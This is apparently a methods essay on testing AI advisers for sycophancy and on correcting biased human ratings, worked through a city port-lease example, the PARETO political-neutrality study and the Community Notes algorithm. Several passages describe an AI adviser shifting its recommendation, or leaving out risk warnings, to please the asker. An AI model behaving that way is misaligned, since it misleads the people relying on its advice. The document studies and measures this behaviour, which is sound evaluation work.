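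An evaluator can adapt the calculation by treating the councillor's opinion as the evidence. Suppose the adviser puts the probability that leasing is better at 0.55 when it doesn't know his view. It also estimates that a councillor in his position would favour leasing with probability 0.60 if leasing were better and 0.50 if it were not. Learning that he favours it should then raise the probability to

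0.55 × 0.60 / (0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.59

and learning that he opposes it should lower the probability to about 0.49. If the adviser actually gives 0.66 and 0.44, its answers differ by 22 points where its own assumptions justify 10. The evaluator has to ask for these probabilities separately, because the share of runs that recommend leasing does not measure them. An adviser that always recommends the likelier option would recommend leasing every time at a probability of 0.55.

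The comparison depends on the adviser's estimate of how well informed the asker is. A sycophantic adviser could pass by treating every asker as an expert. To check for this, the evaluator can vary the asker's credentials and keep the stated view fixed. An adviser that uses opinions as evidence should shift its advice further toward the view of the port's finance director than toward the same view from a resident who says he has read nothing about the proposal. If it shifts as far for both, it is probably responding to the asker's wish for agreement.

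Even a correct Bayesian update on the councillor's opinion may not belong in the memo, because he would then count that opinion twice. A memo meant to give him independent evidence should take account of his facts and goals but not his opinion. The swing in its advice should therefore be close to zero between versions that state different opinions but contain the same facts and goals.

### What a small swing can hide

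An adviser that recommends leasing to everyone has a swing of zero, so it passes the test even if it never reads the accounts. In the port example, it always delivers memo F, the worse of the two. To detect this, the evaluator also needs to change a fact that should affect the recommendation. He could halve the rent in the operator's offer, or add a clause that lets the operator close the terminal, and check whether the adviser recommends leasing less often. He can tell which way these changes should move the recommendation without knowing which option is better.

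The recommendation can also stay the same while the rest of the memo changes. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers. Thirty covered open agreement with a user's opinions, but only 16 covered subtler support through framing, hedging or selective evidence. An adviser's record on one behaviour is a poor guide to its record on another. Ye and colleagues note that a benchmark based on users disputing factual answers ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least.

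Parts of an answer can change in opposite directions. When Kelley and Riedl added a user's profile to requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. In ELEPHANT's paired disputes, models accepted both parties' framing in 76% of cases, far more often than they cleared both of blame. Someone who coded only the verdicts would have missed much of this.

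For the port, the evaluator can take memos with the same recommendation and compare their content across askers. Suppose the adviser recommends leasing to everybody, but 80% of the memos to opponents and 30% of those to supporters include a warning that the contract would bind the city for 40 years. The swing is zero, yet supporters are much less likely to learn about a serious risk. A blind coder can catch this with a checklist of the main arguments and risks, written before the runs begin. The checklist will lack any point that its author didn't think of, so a supporter and an opponent of leasing should each contribute to it.

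## Choosing raters with opposing views

An adviser that gives every asker the same memo can still receive misleading scores if most of its raters share an opinion. In the port example, a pool in which 80% of raters firmly support leasing ranks memo F above the better memo G. A *counterbalanced pool* corrects this by selecting or weighting raters so that opposing priors count equally. The evaluator doesn't need to know the agreement slope λ, but must assume it is equally steep on both sides.

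### Building the pool

The evaluator first needs a question that divides people on the issue. Party allegiance can be a poor substitute, although it is convenient because recruitment platforms already record it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on political issues and recorded each participant's position on the issue itself. The liberal-conservative axis explained the most variation in those positions, but a second axis explained almost as much, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to the second. Most participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore be mostly for or mostly against leasing a port.

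Stray and colleagues searched past opinion surveys for questions that divide people. They found three candidates for gun control and chose the one that offered a choice between the right to own guns and controlling ownership, because its options were the most distinct and pollsters had used it in 39 surveys. For the port, the obvious question is whether the city should lease the terminal or keep it under public management, since that is the subject of the memos. Interviews with a few people on each side may reveal a second disagreement, such as whether to trust official traffic forecasts.

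Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a second axis of disagreement in Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts. The first axis was left-right politics, and they interpreted the second as trust in institutions. Adding the second axis cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third made almost no difference. A pool of raters balanced only on politics could still consist mostly of people who trust institutions, or mostly of people who don't.

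Each candidate then states a position and how firmly they hold it, before seeing any memo. Stray and colleagues asked for positions immediately before the rating. Asking some weeks earlier, as Edwards and Smith did, may put less pressure on raters to score in line with their stated positions. Asking after raters have read the memo is worse, because it may have changed their minds.

Equal numbers of supporters and opponents may not balance the panel if one side holds its view more strongly. If half of the raters are firm supporters (s = 1) and half are lukewarm opponents (s = −0.5), the mean stance is 0.25. With λ at 1, both memos then average 6.25 and G loses its lead. The evaluator can recruit firmer opponents, or bring the mean stance to zero by giving each lukewarm opponent twice the weight of a firm supporter.

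If one side is hard to recruit, the evaluator can average each side's scores separately and take the midpoint. The 80 to 20 pool then gives F (7.0 + 5.0) / 2 = 6.0 and G (5.5 + 7.5) / 2 = 6.5, their true values. This costs precision, because a few people now carry half the weight. If individual scores vary equally on both sides, a pool of S supporters and O opponents is as precise as an evenly split pool of

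4 × S × O / (S + O)

raters. A pool of 80 and 20 is worth 64 raters, and one of 95 and 5 is worth only 19. It is better to recruit more of the scarce side, even at a higher price. Stray and colleagues aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 when conservatives were slow to sign up.

The evaluator should also assign memos to raters at random. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe research on the pilot version of Community Notes in which contributors tended to rate notes from the opposing political side and skip those from their own. If port raters chose memos the same way, opponents of leasing would mostly score memo F and supporters memo G, and both memos would look worse than they are. Giving each rater the same number of memos prevents a few enthusiasts from dominating the results.

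Finally, the evaluator reports each side's average score next to any combined score, because a combined score of 6.0 could mean 6.0 from both sides, or 7.0 from one and 5.0 from the other.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues' PARETO dataset covers 20 issues on which Americans are divided, with ten questions per issue taken from Reddit and worded anywhere from neutrally to strongly for or against. Each question received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. For the other three, GPT-5.4 was told to write one argument for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side one short paragraph and reached no verdict.

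Each participant received four random issues. For each issue, participants stated their position, read one randomly chosen answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings, which Stray and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average approval across all 20 issues. The sides are based on participants' positions on each issue, not on how they described their politics.

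| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side scored its own argument 0.27 higher than the other side's. If the two arguments were equally good, the slope is about 0.135, or 1.35 on a ten-point scale, which is fairly close to the 1 in the port example. The comparison is rough because approval may differ from a judgment of quality, and participants reported which side they took but not how firmly.

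The make-up of a pool can also decide which answer ranks higher. When the two sides are weighted equally, GPT's balanced answer averages 0.685 and its default answer 0.66. In a pool that is 80% liberal, the default answer would score slightly higher, at 0.696 against 0.688.

On average, participants' approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for an argument for their own side. The gap reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. The results for individual issues are less certain than the overall averages, because only about 190 people rated each type of answer on a given issue.

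Agreement that the answer was "fair" fell by no more than 2% between the one-sided and balanced answers, so people found an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that presented both. Asking about fairness instead of approval therefore probably won't avoid the prior-agreement effect.

### When one side reacts more strongly

An equal split restores the true scores only if λ is the same on both sides. It would not restore them if, for example, λ were 0.8 for supporters of leasing and 1.6 for opponents.

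| Memo | True quality | Score from a supporter | Score from an opponent | Average with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (lease) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| G (do not lease) | 6.5 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Memo G still scores higher, but its lead is 1.3 points instead of 0.5. If supporters had the steeper slope, F would average 6.4 and G 6.1, so the worse memo would score higher. The error in the lead equals the difference between the two slopes.

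Ratings of research on violent video games show that such a difference is plausible. The earlier estimate of λ from those ratings relied on assuming equal slopes and a difference in quality between the two studies. If the studies were equally good, the slopes would be 0.75 for believers and 0.40 for skeptics. In PARETO the two sides reacted about equally on average, but an average over 20 issues is weak evidence about any one of them.

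The scores from the two sides are not enough to determine each side's slope. In the table, supporters rate F 1.1 points above G, and opponents rate it 3.7 points below. These gaps show that the two slopes add up to 2.4, but not how large each one is. The slopes could be 0.8 for supporters and 1.6 for opponents, with G 0.5 points better, or 1.2 for both sides, with G 1.3 points better.

An evaluator can check for unequal slopes by recruiting a third group of undecided raters. Their stance in the model is zero, so they score F at 6.0 and G at 6.5 whatever the slopes are. If their scores differ clearly from the midpoint of the two sides' scores, the slopes may be unequal, and the evaluator can estimate each one from the distance between that side's scores and the undecided group's. With slopes of 0.8 for supporters and 1.6 for opponents, giving supporters two-thirds of the weight and opponents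 one-third brings the averages back to 6.0 and 6.5. The check fails if the "undecided" raters secretly lean one way or care too little about the port to read closely. The evaluator can also measure every rater's beliefs and adjust the scores by regression, which uses the data more fully.

### Combining the two sides' scores

So far the combined score has been the mean of the two sides' scores. An evaluator might prefer the minimum, which is the score from the side that likes the memo less, or a rule that favors equal approval. To see how these differ, suppose the adviser also writes memo H, which sets out both cases and recommends nothing. Its true quality is 5.8, the lowest of the three. Neither side has a reason to tilt its score, and both slopes are 1 again.

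| Memo | Supporters | Opponents | Mean | Minimum | Difference between sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (lease) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| G (do not lease) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| H (no recommendation) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as the one with *maximum equal approval*. The evaluator first discards any answer if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. From the remaining answers, called the *Pareto frontier*, the evaluator picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally could win.

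All three port memos are on the frontier, so maximum equal approval selects H. The minimum also selects H, and only the mean selects G. Stray and colleagues show that measuring imbalance by the difference, the ratio or the minimum leads to the same answer if the possible answers vary smoothly enough for one on the frontier to receive exactly equal approval. With only a few possible answers, the measures can lead to different results. In PARETO the choice of measure made little difference, and the balanced answer won on 60% of issues under each.

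They argue for equal approval because they think the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree. This reasoning suits a chatbot answering the public's questions about abortion. A council that wants the better-argued memo should use the mean, which estimates quality directly when the slopes are equal.

Community Notes combines ratings without asking anyone's position. X explains on its help page that a note appears under a post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule, which requires agreement between people who have disagreed in past ratings. X's algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings themselves. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, give the formula:

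predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term measures how lenient the rater is, and the note term measures how helpful the note is after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint. The last part is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. This is nearly the port equation, with the note's viewpoint in place of d and the rater's viewpoint in place of λ × s.

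The algorithm finds the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the rater and note terms than on the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so as much approval as possible is attributed to shared viewpoints, and only the rest raises the note's term. A note must have a term of at least 0.40 to be published, and a note with a term of −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same formula, penalties and thresholds. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X's current system adds further models and filters, but each model still places viewpoints on a single axis.

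Unlike a simple split, the model corrects for lenient raters and allows some people to react more strongly than others. But it does not solve the problem of unequal slopes. All the predictions stay the same if the same constant is added to every rater's viewpoint and that constant times each note's viewpoint is subtracted from that note's term. The penalties therefore determine, possibly wrongly, how much of a note's score counts as helpfulness.

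The model also needs a lot of data. The original version excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had given fewer than ten. A council with two memos cannot use it, but a developer whose raters score thousands of memos could.

### Problems with approval from both sides

One objection is that raters with opposing views will agree only on bland answers. The port example supports this for some scoring rules. Under either the minimum rule or maximum equal approval, any neutral memo with a quality above 5.5 beats G, even if it is almost a full point worse. An adviser trained on such scores would learn not to recommend anything.

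Participants' comments in PARETO suggest that people approve of balanced answers without finding them well supported. Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments by theme. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised its respectful tone and 66% its even-handedness, but only 3% mentioned evidence and 9% a reasoned stance. Among people who liked a default answer, 10% mentioned evidence and 20% a reasoned stance. The instructions explain part of this gap, since balanced answers had to cover both sides in 150 words and could not take a position. Few people disliked the balanced answers, but those who did complained of canned phrasing and false balance more often than people who disliked the default answers did.

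The port evaluator can largely avoid the problem by requiring every memo to make a recommendation. If some memos have to remain neutral, he should compare them only with each other.

Cross-side approval can also penalise a memo that is correct but unwelcome. Suppose supporters of leasing mark memo G down because it reveals that the operator broke its contract in another city. If the two sides' scores are averaged and the slopes are equal, opponents' higher scores offset this. If the lower score is used instead, or both sides must approve, the supporters can block the memo by themselves.

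Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* using simulated notes and raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. They found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes and was highly sensitive to rater bias. The original system also dropped raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the algorithm's provisional verdicts. This filter removes careless raters, but it can also remove raters who are right when most others are wrong.

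Data from X show which notes go unpublished, but not whether they should have been published. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least over trust in institutions and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse, since their helpfulness terms stayed low even when Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a model that included both politics and trust in institutions. A counterbalanced pool doesn't protect a memo that contradicts what both sides believe, so such memos need other methods.

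The most basic objection is that approval from both sides measures whether a memo is acceptable, not whether it is sound. Participants' responses to PARETO's seven statements correlated strongly, even though the statements covered topics as different as fairness, bias and how well the answer summarised the issue. Stray and colleagues conclude that all seven measure a single attitude, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval. They acknowledge that approval differs from truth, but expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy. They leave this for future research to test.

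Fact-checking offers better evidence because the crowd's ratings can be compared with an outside standard. Wojcik and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the accuracy of news headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. This supports using balanced crowds to check short factual claims, but lay raters may find a port memo much harder to check because it depends on a chain of assumptions about rents, traffic and labour relations.

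Twitter's own test also measured more than approval. Wojcik and colleagues showed people misleading posts with or without a note and asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. Notes that the algorithm selected reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that had won at least 84% of contributors' votes. The algorithm's notes were also more popular, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Choosing notes with broad appeal evidently did not make them less informative. The 41% is probably too high, since the researchers used that survey to pick the algorithm. A later survey, with a lower bar for including notes, found a 26% reduction.

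When the port pool includes raters from both camps, every policy memo should have some readers with a motive to look for faults, like the hostile reviewers in Mahoney's experiment. Averaging their scores hides much of what they find, because a low score for a false rent figure looks the same as a low score for an unwelcome conclusion. The evaluator should therefore ask raters to list specific errors and have someone check them.

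He can also test directly whether the scores depend on how sound the analysis is. He puts a serious mistake in the rent calculation in a copy of each memo and gives that copy to a random half of the raters on each side. If both sides mark the faulty copy down, the scores depend at least partly on the quality of the analysis. If only the side that dislikes the recommendation marks it down, the combined average will understate the mistake's effect on quality by about half. If neither side marks it down, the raters are judging only how acceptable they find the memo.

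## Measuring raters' beliefs first and adjusting their scores

An evaluator can't always recruit enough raters from the scarcer side, and raters on the same side may differ widely in how strongly they hold their view. If he records every rater's prior, he can keep his existing raters, estimate the agreement slope λ from their scores, and calculate the score each memo would have received from raters with no view on leasing. The calculation is routine, but its accuracy depends on how well he measures the priors.

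### What to ask, and when

The evaluator needs the direction and strength of each rater's prior, and can get both by asking how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that leasing would turn out better for the city than public management. An answer of p gives the stance s = 2p − 1 in the port equation, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.6. A separate question about which option the rater favours is also useful, because someone may expect a lease to bring in more money and still oppose it for the dockworkers' sake. If the two answers conflict, the rater probably understands "better" differently from the evaluator.

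Two raters can both answer 50%, one because they have studied the accounts and found the case evenly balanced, the other because they have never thought about the port. Asking about confidence, for example how far a good report could move their estimate, distinguishes them. Asking how important the issue is to them helps to identify raters with a motive. A union official and a student may both put the probability at 20%, but only the official has members whose jobs depend on the answer. The evaluator should record confidence and importance separately and check whether λ is steeper among confident or committed raters, because multiplying these measures into the stance would assume that it is.

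If raters state their beliefs only after reading a memo, the analysis will mistake persuasion for bias. Suppose raters have no prior-agreement effect at all. Each reads one memo, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point because some find it better argued than others do. Suppose also that each extra point in a rater's score goes with a shift of 0.2 in the stated stance towards the memo's recommendation. The variance of the true priors in the 80 to 20 pool is 0.64, so beliefs collected afterwards would produce a slope of

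0.2 / (0.64 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.29

even though the true slope is zero.

Asking first has its own risk, because the question may remind raters which side they are on. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. They show that whether researchers ask before or after presenting the material, they can learn little about how people's beliefs change their response to it without added assumptions, such as that being asked first can push answers in only one direction. They cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks, but also a 2023 comparison by Sheagley and Clifford, who found similar results whether researchers had asked just before the experiment or in an earlier survey.

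Blackwell and colleagues also examine a design that randomly assigns when people answer the belief question. The port evaluator can use this design to check whether the question affects ratings, by comparing the average gap between the scores for memos F and G among raters who answered before rating the memos and those who answered after. A larger gap among those who answered first would suggest that the question itself made them more partisan.

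Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, report three experiments on political arguments. In one, according to Hedrih, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the order made no apparent difference to the results. This suggests that both risks were small, at least for familiar topics such as abortion, on which a short argument is unlikely to change many minds. A long memo on a port lease could influence people more, because few have a settled view on the subject.

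Asking the belief question a week or more ahead eases the pressure to be consistent, but some participants drop out. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and invited them a week later to a seemingly unrelated task. Only 39% completed it. If a second session is too expensive, the evaluator can put questions about parking or library hours between the belief question and the memos, so that the port stands out less.

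### The regression

For each score, the evaluator first calculates *agreement*, the product d × s of the memo's direction and the rater's stance. A firm supporter has an agreement of +1 with memo F and −1 with memo G. He then fits

score = memo term + rater term + β × stance + λ × agreement + γ × flaw + κ × flaw × agreement + noise

The memo term is the score a neutral rater of average leniency gives an intact memo. The rater term again measures leniency, and β allows for one camp being more lenient overall. Nobody knows the true quality of F and G, but the evaluator can vary quality by planting an error in some copies, as in the earlier test of the counterbalanced pool. "Flaw" is 1 for those copies and 0 for the rest. If γ is −1.5 and κ is 0.5, firm opponents of a memo's recommendation deduct 2.0 points for the error and firm supporters deduct only 1.0.

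This is a *mixed-effects* regression, which treats the raters' leniencies as draws from a common distribution. It pulls the estimate for a rater who has scored only a few memos towards the average. An evaluator with hundreds of memos can treat the memo terms the same way. With two memos, he should estimate each term freely, because pulling the two estimates together would shrink the difference he wants to measure.

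Finally, he sets stance and flaw to zero and leniency to its average, and reads off the predicted score for each memo. In the 80 to 20 pool the mean stance is 0.6. If he has measured stances perfectly, he estimates λ at 1 and gets

F: 6.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 6.0

G: 5.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 6.5

which are the true values. Suppose 100 raters score both memos and each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The 95% confidence interval for G's lead of 0.5 then runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. Averaging the two camps separately would give the same answer with the same precision, since every rater in this example is firm. The regression is more useful when raters' views vary in strength, or when the evaluator wants to allow for other traits as well.

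A straight-line fit also has the same error as the counterbalanced pool if one side reacts more strongly. With slopes of 0.8 for supporters and 1.6 for opponents, the line gives memo F a score of 5.6 at neutral stance instead of the correct 6.0. Adding the square of the stance, with a separate coefficient for each memo, lets the fit curve and can remove most of this error. The pool then has to include moderates, because the curve can't be estimated from firm supporters and firm opponents alone.

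### What the data must contain

The regression can separate agreement from quality only if the raters include both camps. If every rater firmly favours leasing, F scores 7.0 and G scores 5.5. Those scores fit a λ of 1 if G is half a point better than F, but they also fit a λ of 0.75 if the two memos are equally good.

The memos must also recommend different options. Suppose supporters of leasing give every memo an extra half point, while opponents give every memo half a point less. The evaluator would estimate a slope of 1.5 from memo F alone. The estimate from memo G alone would be 0.5, because there the difference in generosity offsets part of the agreement effect. Averaging the two estimates gives the true slope of 1.0.

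The third condition, that no unmeasured trait influences both what raters believe about leasing and how they score memos on one side, is harder to check. Distrust of AI may affect scores. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they thought an AI system had extracted from company reports, and those who disliked AI caught more of the errors, even though the task had right answers. If opponents of leasing also distrust AI and therefore score all of the adviser's memos lower, the stance and rater terms absorb the difference, but they can't absorb a trait that affects memos on only one side.

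Party loyalty could work this way. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three studies with 3,000 people. In a neutral context, prior beliefs dominated people's judgments of climate arguments, but partisanship had a smaller, separate effect. *The partisan penalty* proposes that partisans rate the other party's reasons lower even when they share its ideological stance. If one party supports the port lease, the evaluator should record raters' party loyalty and let it affect the scores of memos F and G differently, though he can't do this for traits he hasn't thought of.

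### How large the slope is in experiments

Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments used a design close to the one the port evaluator needs. Participants first rated eight political claims on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim on a six-point scale. The good arguments gave strong evidence, while the bad ones used weak evidence and fallacies such as circular reasoning or appeals to authority.

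Participants could tell good arguments from bad, but Hedrih says belief had roughly three times as much effect as quality in the first experiment. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) put the original ratio at about 2.5 in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*.

In the regression from that 2024 paper, a replication with 152 participants, each step up the belief scale raised the rating of an argument for the claim by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. Over the scale's full six steps, belief accounted for an average of about 1.95 points. The largest difference in quality, between good arguments and appeals to authority, accounted for 1.45.

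*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a further experiment with 112 people. Argument ratings differed by 0.20 points for each step on the belief scale, or 1.2 points across the whole scale. Ratings of good and internally inconsistent arguments differed by 0.68 points.

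If the ends of the belief scale count as −1 and +1, λ is half of each total, or about 0.98 and 0.6 points on the six-point rating scale. On a ten-point scale, which has nine steps instead of five, the slopes would be about 1.76 and 1.08. The first is much steeper than the slope of 1 in the port example, and the second is close to it. Comparing the effects of belief and quality is less informative because the result depends on the materials. Quality would have had a larger effect if the bad arguments had been worse, and the figures for belief compare people at opposite extremes.

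As a stricter test in their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann arranged essentially the same sentences on each topic, some for the claim and some against it, into two arguments with opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that participants on the left rated the left-leaning version higher and those on the right preferred the other. The two versions contained almost the same evidence, so differences in evidence can't explain this result.

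The finding has held up in repeated experiments, but the same researchers ran most of them. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists one success, the 2024 paper. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for immigration among 840 British adults. Both papers share an author with the original.

An evaluator should estimate the slope from their own material rather than borrow one of these slopes, because it depends on the material as well as the raters. In the climate studies, people relied less on their prior beliefs when a hostile partisan attack accompanied an argument. The port evaluator should therefore use port memos.

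### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination

Agreement can affect a rater's judgment in two ways that require different remedies. *Signal detection theory* treats a rater as forming an impression of how strong a memo is and accepting it if the impression exceeds a threshold. Agreement may lower the threshold, so that the rater accepts more memos of every kind. It may also reduce *discrimination*, the rater's ability to tell sound memos from faulty ones. Discrimination is

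z(share of sound memos accepted) − z(share of faulty memos accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The planted errors tell the evaluator which memos are faulty. The figures below are invented.

| Memo's recommendation | Sound memos accepted | Faulty memos accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Welcome, if only the threshold falls | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
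| Welcome, if discrimination also falls | 84% | 69% | 0.5 |

If agreeing with the advice only lowers raters' threshold, the evaluator can subtract the effect of agreement and recover a useful score. If agreement makes raters worse at telling good advice from bad, subtraction lowers the average score but doesn't restore their ability to spot faults. The evaluator would then have to give more weight to raters who are better at finding errors, or help the others find them. In the third climate study, a brief warning that an argument might contain a fallacy helped people tell weak arguments from strong ones.

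The regression uses κ to test for poorer discrimination, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose the threshold for welcome memos drops until raters accept 98% of the sound ones and 84% of the faulty ones. Discrimination is still about 1, but the gap between the two percentages has shrunk from 34 points to 14. Someone fitting a linear model to these percentages would wrongly conclude that agreement had made the raters less discerning. The top of a ten-point scale can compress scores in the same way.

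The choice of method changed the conclusion in Deans-Browne and Singmann's own work. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, they analysed one set of ratings twice. A linear mixed model showed no interaction between belief and argument quality. A signal detection analysis, with the ratings divided into "good" and "bad", showed that discrimination rose with the strength of participants' beliefs. They had not expected it to rise, and suggest that the methods may have given different results because they make different assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Linear models in the later replications also showed no interaction, but those studies had 152 and 112 participants and could have missed a modest one.

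Models for ordered categories don't assume that the steps on a rating scale are equal. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts the odds that a rater chooses one category over the one below it. The odds depend on the item, the rater's severity and a threshold for each category. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually treat a rater's severity as constant, which may be unrealistic if the rater's bias varies between the subjects being rated. The prior-agreement effect is such a bias, so the port evaluator would need to add an agreement term to the model. If the linear and ordered models rank the memos differently, he should report both results.

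### When the belief measure is noisy

People don't answer belief questions consistently, so their recorded stances contain random noise. This noise flattens the estimated slope and widens its margin of error, whereas random noise in the scores only widens the margin. Some raters recorded as the firmest supporters actually hold weaker views, so their scores are less tilted than the true slope would predict from their recorded stances. This flattening, called *attenuation*, is greater when the measure's *reliability* is lower. Reliability is the share of the variation in recorded stances that reflects real differences between raters. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the raters' true stances and scores, the estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability.

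With a reliability of 0.7, the port evaluator estimates λ at 0.7 instead of 1.0. The mean recorded stance is still 0.6, so he lowers F's average by 0.42 points to 6.18 and raises G's by the same amount to 6.32. G now correctly ranks above F, but each score is still off by 0.18, or 30% of the original bias of 0.6. With a reliability below about 0.58, F would still score higher than G.

One remedy is to ask several equally good questions and average the answers. If their errors are independent, the average of k questions with reliability r has a reliability of

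k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Asking two questions about a belief instead of one raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and asking four raises it to 0.90. The other remedy is to divide the estimated slope by the reliability, which can be estimated as the correlation between two equally good measures of the same belief. If that correlation is 0.7, an estimated slope of 0.7 is corrected to 0.7 / 0.7 = 1.0.

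| Method | Slope used | Memo F | Memo G | G's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 6.60 | 5.90 | −0.70 |
| One belief question | 0.70 | 6.18 | 6.32 | 0.14 |
| Average of two questions | 0.82 | 6.11 | 6.39 | 0.29 |
| Average of four questions | 0.90 | 6.06 | 6.44 | 0.38 |
| One question, slope divided by 0.7 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the reliability removes the whole bias on average, but it widens the slope's margin of error by about 43%. It overcorrects if the evaluator underestimates the reliability. For example, using 0.5 would put the slope at 1.4 and G's lead at 0.98, almost twice its true value. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, the correlation overstates the reliability and the correction is too small. Spacing the questions out and wording them differently helps. Recruiting a pool with a mean stance near zero helps more, because there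 is little to subtract.

All of this assumes that errors average zero. They can't if raters can only answer "for" or "against", because a firm supporter can be misrecorded only as an opponent. Suppose such a question puts one rater in ten on the wrong side. In the 80 to 20 pool, the recorded opponents then include many real supporters, and F, the worse memo, still scores higher after adjustment, at 6.28 to G's 6.22. This is a strong reason to use several graded questions.

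Research on how consistently people rate AI systems suggests that a reliability of 0.7 could be optimistic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which people scored AI answers or the harmfulness of prompts on 100-point scales. They compared the scores each person gave to very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in the PRISM dataset and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Neither dataset measures beliefs, but Ghafouri and colleagues also cite Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly over time. Raters who have never thought about the port may be equally inconsistent about leasing.

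Removing inconsistent raters can introduce a different bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Part of this difference may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves models trained on the ratings. The port evaluator should report his adjusted scores with and without the inconsistent raters, and check whether removing them excludes more people from one camp.

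### When the prior reflects expertise

The regression can also remove too much. Suppose the supporters of leasing are mostly port-finance specialists, who can see that a technical argument in memo F is sound. The memo deserves 6.4, but opponents can't follow the argument and would give the memo only 5.6 even if they had no prior. If the true λ is 0.6, supporters give F 6.4 + 0.6 = 7.0 and opponents give it 5.6 − 0.6 = 5.0. These are the same scores as in the original example, so the evaluator would again estimate a slope of 1.0 and adjust F to 6.0, which is 0.4 points too low because he would have treated the supporters' expert knowledge as bias.

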